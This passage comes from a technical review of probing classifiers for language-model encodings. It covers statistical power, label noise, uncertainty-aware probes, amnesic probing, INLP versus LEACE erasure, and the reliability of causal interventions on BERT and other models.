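Wrong labels make the classes look more alike. Conneau and colleagues judged their parser's output correct for 84% to 88% of the sentences they checked, depending on the task. If 15% of the tense labels are wrong at random, each labelled class contains some sentences of the other tense, which shrinks the difference between the class averages by 30%. For s = 1 and 1,000 sentences, the probe's true accuracy then falls from 60% to 57%. The measured accuracy is lower still, at 55%, because the test labels also contain errors. These figures assume random errors, but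 a parser's errors are partly systematic.

An attribute may also leave no trace in some sentences. In "They put the books away", for example, nothing shows whether the verb is past or present. Hai and Li model this case with a fraction α of informative inputs, and assume that the others lie halfway between the two classes whatever their label. The highest possible AUROC is then:

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

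The three terms cover pairs in which both, one or neither of the inputs is informative. For s = 4, the ceiling is 0.998 if every sentence is informative and 0.72 if 30% are. Hai and Li study social bias, where a probe predicts a demographic attribute such as gender. Researchers usually test such probes on sentences that all contain an explicit marker, such as "he" or "she", so the near-perfect scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary text.

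### How many sentences real comparisons need

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured how much data researchers need to detect a difference between two probing set-ups. They used four of Conneau and colleagues' benchmark tasks, including Tense, with four training sentences for every test sentence. For each dataset size, they estimated the statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and considered 0.8 sufficient.

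One experiment deliberately weakened an encoding by adding random noise to averaged static word vectors. On Tense, 1,024 test sentences were enough to distinguish the original vectors from a copy with noise of variance 0.1, but noise of variance 0.03 required up to 16,384. Comparing BERT with averaged static vectors on the same task required 4,096. On BShift, there was no reliable difference between logistic regression and a small MLP even with 16,384 test sentences.

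Zhu and colleagues also propose a way to choose a dataset's size in advance. Researchers run a small pilot study, halve the difference in accuracy between the two set-ups, and use a theorem from learning theory to find how many training sentences would keep the error below that value. For BERT and the static vectors, the recommended size varied widely with the pilot, from about 158,000 to 4.6 million sentences, although 16,384 had been enough in practice.

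The calculation also miscounts the different probes that training could produce, a number the theorem requires. Zhu and colleagues multiply the number of weights, 769, by 2³², the number of values each weight can take. Because the weights vary independently, the correct count is 2³² raised to the power of 769. Using it would make the recommendations roughly 350 times larger, far too large to be useful. The power estimates are the better guide because they don't depend on the theorem.

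### Too little data or no clear answer

A probe that gives both tenses a probability of 50% may have seen too few examples, or the vector may not contain enough information to determine the tense. An ordinary probe's output doesn't distinguish these cases. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* separates them by using a probability distribution over many linear classifiers instead of training just one.

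With few examples, the classifiers that fit the data give different predictions for a new input, and the method reports low knowledge. As examples are added, the predictions converge. If they converge on a probability near 50%, the method reports high fuzziness, meaning that more data would not settle the label.

The paper illustrates this with olives. People disagree about whether an olive is a fruit, and the method gave a 57% probability that it is, with high confidence in that figure. It gave a 91% probability that an olive on a tree was a "blicket", a made-up word that might apply only to olives in cocktails, but with low confidence because there was so little evidence.

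One test used artificial images with a known share of the positive labels flipped. The method's probabilities matched the true share more closely than those of 100 linear probes trained on random resamples of the data. When half of the positive labels were flipped, the linear probes became confident after about eight examples, even though those labels were random.

The method only partly addresses weak encoding because it can't distinguish it from noisy labels. If two classes overlap heavily, the vector leaves the label uncertain even when every training label is correct. The classifiers are also linear in a rescaled version of the vector, so an attribute that no weighted sum can recover would look weakly encoded even if a nonlinear probe could recover it clearly. The paper tested the method on images, not on sentence encodings.

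### A signal that training made almost invisible

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Hidden, Not Deleted* how ordinary training can weaken a feature until a linear probe misses it. They used a small autoencoder, a network that compresses 16 input features, each present 10% of the time, into four numbers and then rebuilds the features from those numbers. They first trained the network to stop reporting one feature, B, without changing how it compressed the input. A linear probe on the four numbers still detected B with an AUROC of 0.867.

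Next, they trained the whole network to rebuild only the other 15 features. B's effect on the four numbers shrank to about an eightieth of what it had been, although nothing in this second stage rewarded the network for reducing B's effect. The effect probably shrank because B shares the four numbers with the other features, so its presence disturbs their reconstruction. When they set B to zero in every training input, its effect on the four numbers did not shrink.

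| Probe for B | Before B was suppressed | After training on the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.931 | 0.718 |
| Boosted trees, with slight noise | 0.915 | 0.506 |

After this training, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to chance. A more flexible probe, which combines many decision trees, still reached 0.718, but its AUROC fell to 0.506 when the researchers added noise of about 10% of the typical size of the four numbers.

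The design of the inputs probably explains much of the tree probe's success. In about a fifth of the inputs, none of the other 15 features is present, so the four numbers are exactly zero if B is absent and very slightly different from zero if it is present. Slight noise hides this difference. Without noise, a probe that got only these inputs right and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.68.

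This network doesn't process sentences, and real sentence encodings always reflect many properties at once, so they offer no such clean cases. Still, the experiment shows that the information a flexible probe recovers may be too fragile for practical use.

### Word content and geometry in sentence encodings

The clearest possible example in sentence encodings is the autoencoder in the benchmark of Conneau and colleagues, which scored 17.5% on word content (WC), while its untrained version scored 88.8%. They suspected that the autoencoder's encoding was too complex for their MLP to decode, but the published WC scores come from logistic regression, which consistently beat the MLP on this task.

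The probe has only about 100 training sentences per word, which is little data for learning a complex code. But both encoders were tested on the same 1,000 words with the same amount of data, so the number of classes alone can't explain the gap. Training an encoder doesn't always make words harder to recover either, since the version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 87.3%. The gap may arise because an autoencoder has to record each word together with its position. If the same word affects the vector differently in each position, a probe has only a few examples of each combination to learn from.

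The information may also be missing from the vector. The autoencoder learned to reproduce sentences from the European Parliament, while the probing sentences come from novels, so it may be much worse at preserving words that are common in novels but rare in parliamentary debates. Conneau and colleagues report no test of whether it could reproduce the probing sentences. Such a test would help show whether the information is missing, because any word the decoder can recover from the vector must be encoded there.

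Researchers sometimes compare encodings without a probe, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Cosine similarity is also a poor test for weakly encoded attributes. For example, the vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, although their third numbers are identical. If that number is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present, a probe that reads only the third number correctly classifies both vectors as past tense.

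Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found a similar mismatch in four models related to BERT. They represented each sentence in three ways, using the average of its token vectors, the vector of the special classification token, and the vector of a random token. In Electra and DeBERTa, the average and the classification token's vector are almost perpendicular, yet linear probes did about equally well on both across a benchmark of 216 tasks. In RoBERTa, all three vectors are close together, but the probes' scores on them differed widely.

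Nastase and Merlo trained a network to compress sentence encodings from 768 numbers to five while keeping the sentence's phrase structure, such as a noun phrase followed by a prepositional phrase and a verb phrase. For Electra, a network trained on one type of encoding also worked on the others, so the types must store this structure in much the same way despite their low cosine similarity. They conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which cosine similarity doesn't capture.

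The method failed on DeBERTa, even though linear probes had scored well there on other syntactic tasks. Nastase and Merlo suggest that DeBERTa organises its vectors differently because it handles words and their positions separately. The method had 2,576 training examples and a bottleneck of five numbers, so its failure is only weak evidence that DeBERTa's encodings lack phrase structure.

### What a failed probe shows

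*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative probing result as weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe can't decode the property at the chosen point in the network. When data are scarce, it doesn't show even that, since a linear probe trained on more examples might succeed. When data are plentiful, a different type of probe might still succeed where a linear one fails. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a nonlinear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. In theory, a network could even use information that no practical probe can read. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting them. Such computation is too slow for many purposes, so trained networks are unlikely to work this way.

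A failed probe is more informative if researchers choose beforehand the smallest separation that would matter to them and calculate how likely their experiment is to detect it. In the 768-dimensional example, a study with 100 training and 100 test sentences has an 80% probability of scoring significantly above chance only if the separation s is at least about 1.9. An ideal probe would be right 83% of the time at that separation, so such a study could easily miss an attribute that is quite strongly encoded. With the benchmark's 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences, the required separation falls to about 0.11, where even an ideal probe would be right only 52% of the time.

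In the benchmark's own results, logistic regression on averaged static vectors scored at chance on SOMO. Because the task has so much data, this score is good evidence that altered and unaltered sentences have almost the same average encoding. The encodings still contain some information about the alteration, since the MLP beat chance.

Hai and Li turn this kind of calculation into a rule for audits of social bias. For small separations, a test on n sentences has an 80% chance of detecting the attribute at the usual 5% significance level only if the fraction of informative sentences exceeds about 5.1/(s√n). Below that fraction, they argue, an auditor should report that the audit was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. The rule is optimistic for trained probes because it assumes the best direction is known rather than learned from data. For s = 1 and 100 test sentences, the rule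 requires about half of them to be informative. A difference-in-means probe trained on 100 sentences would need about 1,230 test sentences for the same power, even if every sentence were informative.

Formulas like these depend on assumptions about the encodings, but researchers can avoid those assumptions by planting a known signal. They divide their sentences into two random groups, add a small fixed vector to every encoding in one group, and train the probe to tell the groups apart. Repeating this with different random groups and smaller added vectors shows which separations the procedure can reliably detect with the real covariance, sample size and regularisation. The added vectors should point in several directions, including some in which the encodings vary little, because a regularised probe may find a signal in one direction and miss an equally separated one in another.

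*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a related check in a study of whether language models can report changes researchers make to their internal states. A model's failure to report a change means little if the change left no trace or the scoring would miss a correct report. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe to confirm that the changes were detectable, and compared it with 200 probes trained on shuffled labels. They also ran the full test on a model they had trained to report such changes, to make sure the test could give a positive result.

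Planting a shift in the encodings measures only how sensitive a probe is to shifts. To test whether a probe would detect an attribute that affects the spread of the vectors, researchers would have to plant a difference in spread, for example by adding noise along one direction to the encodings of half the sentences.

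## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A network uses an attribute if changing only that attribute in its vectors changes its output in the matching way. For example, a probe may show that a network's vector for "The cats" encodes a plural subject, but the network could still have continued with "run" instead of "runs" for some other reason. Researchers can edit the vector so that it encodes a singular subject and check whether the network now gives "runs" a higher probability than "run". This is difficult because nobody knows exactly which part of the vector encodes only number.

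### Encoders that did not need the attribute

A simpler test needs no editing. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on a task for which an attribute was useless, then checked whether a probe could still find it. The task was natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. They made similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

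For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of the original data, in which the attribute did vary. They then trained an MLP probe with 200 hidden units on the encodings, using the Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum tasks from the 2018 benchmark. The table shows probe accuracy for a BiLSTM that averages its states.

| Task | Pretrained word vectors, attribute varied | Pretrained word vectors, attribute constant | Random initial word vectors, attribute varied | Random initial word vectors, attribute constant |
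|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| SubjNum | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| ObjNum | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The 12 comparisons with pretrained word vectors covered four encoders and three attributes. The largest difference was 2.6 points, and in two cases the encoder that never needed the attribute scored higher. Most of the information came from the pretrained vectors. Without them, the scores fell sharply but stayed well above the 50% baseline. Word identity may explain part of the remaining accuracy above the baseline, since a probe can learn that the vector for "was" tends to accompany past-tense sentences even if that vector started out random.

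However, the attribute was only roughly constant. The rules for selecting sentences agreed with the benchmark's own tense labels 89% of the time, and verbs outside the main clause could be in any tense. A second experiment avoided this problem by using strings of the letters a and b. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant c at a random position in half of the strings. The network solved the task perfectly, yet a classifier could detect the c from the network's encodings with 90.3% accuracy. Smaller encoders also solved the task but kept less information about the c, so spare capacity may be one reason that irrelevant attributes remain in encodings.

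Ravichander and colleagues also tried to use training to remove information about the c from the encodings. They added an adversary, a classifier that predicts whether the string contains a c, and trained the encoder to make the adversary fail while still solving the main task. They then trained a new classifier on the encodings. At all six strengths of adversarial training, the adversary did no better than chance, but the new classifier was at least 94.5% accurate. The c was easier to detect than in encodings trained without an adversary.

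If a network still does its task after adversarial training removes an attribute, it did not need that attribute. Failing to remove an attribute does not show whether the network needs it, since removal failed here even though the network did not need the c.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing an attribute from the vectors of a trained network. Their main experiments used BERT's final word vectors, from which the network predicts words. The procedure has four steps:

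1. Train a linear probe for the attribute. For a probe with a single weight vector w, subtract from each vector its component along w, using the same formula with which Li and Kim removed correlated directions from their probes. With w = (1, 2), for example, the vector (4, 3) becomes (2, −1), and its score, the dot product with w, is 0. The probe can no longer tell any two vectors apart.
2. Train a new probe on the edited vectors, since other directions usually still carry the attribute, and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new probe scores within one point of the majority baseline. This is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.
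3. Feed the edited vectors to the network's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.
4. Repeat the test after removing the same number of random directions, because any large edit may do damage.

The table shows the results. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Attribute | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, attribute removal |
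|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

In another control, the researchers restored the removed information by attaching a vector for the correct label to each edited vector, then retrained the output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, word accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the label was enough to make up for what the removal had destroyed. For grammatical relations, it recovered to only 73.8%, which suggests that removing 738 of 768 directions also destroyed much other information.

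The kind of errors matters as well as their number. When Elazar and colleagues masked a word and removed part-of-speech information from BERT's encodings, its accuracy at predicting the word fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT replaced words such as "and" and "of" with "rotate" and "say", the kind of mistake a network without part-of-speech information should make.

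### Probe accuracy and the effect of removal

Across the six attributes, Elazar and colleagues report a rank correlation of about 0.09 between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, and conclude that a high probing score doesn't show that a network uses the attribute. The conclusion is sound, but the correlation supports it only weakly. With six attributes, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Raw accuracy also ignores the baselines, and the probe for names is only 7 points above its baseline. Ranking the attributes by gain over baseline gives a correlation of 0.77.

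The effect was also larger the more directions were removed for an attribute, and that number ranged from 22 for the ends of phrases to 738 for grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make it hard to compare the importance of attributes.

The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a linear probe finds them easily, yet removing them from the last layer did not lower accuracy. They may matter earlier, since removing them from the middle layers lowered accuracy somewhat when the word was hidden. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that unchanged performance does not prove that information is unused, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same output in another way.

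Removal can also be incomplete. After Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had evidently rebuilt the attribute from information that remained. A nonlinear trace can survive even when every linear probe fails, as a faint signal survived suppression in the autoencoder described earlier.

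### When removal takes too much

INLP uses probes to find the attribute it removes, so errors in the probes lead to errors in the removal. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can give weight to a correlated attribute even when the intended attribute alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose the first number in an encoding depends only on tense and the second only on sentiment. The past-tense sentences are at (1, 1), (2, −1) and (3, 0.5), and the present-tense ones are at the opposite points, (−1, −1), (−2, 1) and (−3, −0.5). The first number alone is enough to separate the tenses. But INLP's probes are support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. That distance is 1 if the probe uses only the first number and 1.34 if it gives the two numbers weights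 of 2 and 1, so the probe uses sentiment as well.

Removing the tense direction (2, 1) from the sentence encoding (3, 0.5) leaves (0.4, −0.8), which reverses the sign of the second number. A sentiment classifier that uses only the second number now gets this sentence wrong, although it never used tense. In an amnesic probing experiment, the error would count as evidence that the classifier uses tense.

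Kumar and colleagues found such damage in practice. They trained a classifier to detect contradictions between sentences, and kept the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never" constant in the training data so that it would not rely on negation. They then used INLP to remove negation from its encodings. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Comparing this drop with the effect of removing random directions does little to show that it is misleading, because random directions rarely coincide with the correlated attribute and so do much less harm.

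### Exact linear erasure

INLP needs many rounds partly because a probe's weights don't point in the direction in which the class averages differ. In the earlier example with two correlated numbers, the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the best probe computes x₁ − 0.8x₂. Removing that probe's direction moves the averages to (0.39, 0.49) and (−0.39, −0.49), which still differ enough for a new probe to be right 68% of the time. A second round removes the tense, but it also removes everything else, because the vector has only two dimensions.

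*LEACE* avoids the repetition. Since linear probes with a convex loss fail exactly when all classes have the same average, as described earlier, the paper derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. For two classes, with δ as the difference between their averages, μ as the overall average and Σ as the covariance of all the vectors, the edit is:

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

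In the example, this replaces x₁ with 0.8x₂, the best linear guess at x₁ without knowing the tense, and leaves x₂ unchanged. This single step removes everything a linear probe could use to predict the tense.

To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's encodings, LEACE removes 17 directions, while INLP removes 360 and still leaves a probe above the majority baseline. The method also affects where BERT seems to use this information most. Erasing it has the largest effect on word prediction in layer 11 with LEACE, but in layer 6 with INLP.

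In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiments of Elazar and colleagues on three of the attributes. They also tested Mean Projection, which removes the directions between class averages without adjusting for covariance. The table shows BERT's word accuracy for the 45 parts of speech, starting from 94.1%.

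| Method | Directions in the random control | Random removal | Attribute removal | After giving the labels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 4.9% | 14.6% | 92.2% |
| Mean Projection | 45 | 93.9% | 65.4% | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 45 | 94.0% | 71.0% | 96.8% |

In this rerun, INLP failed its control, because removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing part of speech or grammatical relations did. With the other two methods, removing the attribute lowered accuracy more than removing random directions, which had almost no effect, so there is still evidence that BERT uses part of speech. But the effect is much smaller than the original fall to 12.3% suggested. For the 12 broader tags, LEACE lowered accuracy by 4 points.

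*LEACE* also reports removing part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a network worse than a predictor that ignores context, so some of this damage probably comes from feeding the layers vectors unlike any they received in training.

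The method also works on encodings of whole texts. The researchers erased gender from BERT's encodings of short biographies, which a separate classifier used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but the average gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The classifier had therefore been using gender, or something correlated with it.

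Exact erasure cannot show whether the model used the erased attribute or something correlated with it. If past-tense sentences contain more negation, the difference between the class averages includes negation, and LEACE removes that too when it erases tense. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label, but it does not protect attributes that researchers haven't labeled.

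### Scoring the interventions

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of failure. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the intended attribute, and selectivity is how little it changes other attributes. This is unrelated to the selectivity measured with control tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S), is the edit's reliability. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

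The test used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The intended attribute was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the other attribute was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). To score each edit, Canby and colleagues trained separate probes on other sentences, sampled so that the numbers of the two nouns were independent. This keeps the scoring probes from relying on the correlation that Kumar and colleagues warn about.

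| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses the attribute, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | Reverse the attribute, nonlinear | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the attribute, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the attribute, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These scores are for BERT's last layer. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the vector across the boundary instead of onto it. In the earlier example, removal turned (4, 3), with a score of 10, into (2, −1), with a score of 0. Subtracting the same amount again gives (0, −5), with a score of −10. BERT originally ranked the right verb form above the wrong one in 98.6% of the sentences, and after AlterRep it almost always ranked the wrong one higher. Antverg and Belinkov similarly found that moving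 neurons towards the other class changed BERT's output words far more effectively than setting them to zero.

Canby and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because removal produces vectors that no sentence would produce. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, but no English sentence has a subject without number. As they acknowledge, this also weakens the comparison. They count removal as complete only if a probe gives singular and plural a probability of 50% each, and a probe that was not trained on such vectors may not do so even if the removal worked.

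They also reply that Kumar and colleagues' criticism covers only linear removal and concerns what a network could learn to use after further training. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't fit Kumar and colleagues' main experiments, which kept the classifier frozen during removal.

No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear edits did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful edit may also damage more unrelated information, which makes it harder to attribute a change in behaviour to the attribute. Another approach, activation patching, takes the replacement from a real sentence. Researchers run the network on a sentence with a plural subject, extract the vector's component along the probe's directions and insert it while the network processes a sentence with a singular subject.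 The network does produce the inserted component naturally, although its combination with the rest of the vector may still be unusual.

### Changing number without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, argue that a probe's boundary may not match the way the network itself encodes an attribute. Their method uses the network's own output layer instead. To change the subject of "The key" from singular to plural, it moves the vector in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". In the last layer, this direction is simply the difference between the two words' output weights:

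h′ = h + α(u_are − u_is)

Here α sets the size of the step. The method can also raise several plural forms at once, such as "are" and "were". Khorasani and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. They used the same three scores as Canby and colleagues, and sentences from the same agreement dataset. The method was more reliable than earlier methods on both models.

Adding α(u_are − u_is) to the last-layer vector is a good way to control the verb, but weaker evidence that the network uses number. The edit raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by α‖u_are − u_is‖², whatever the vector encodes. The same method could replace "is" with an unrelated word such as "banana", which would not show that the network uses a corresponding attribute of the subject. A more demanding test would edit an earlier layer and look for effects of number that the edit did not target, such as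 whether the network later refers to the key as "it" or "they".
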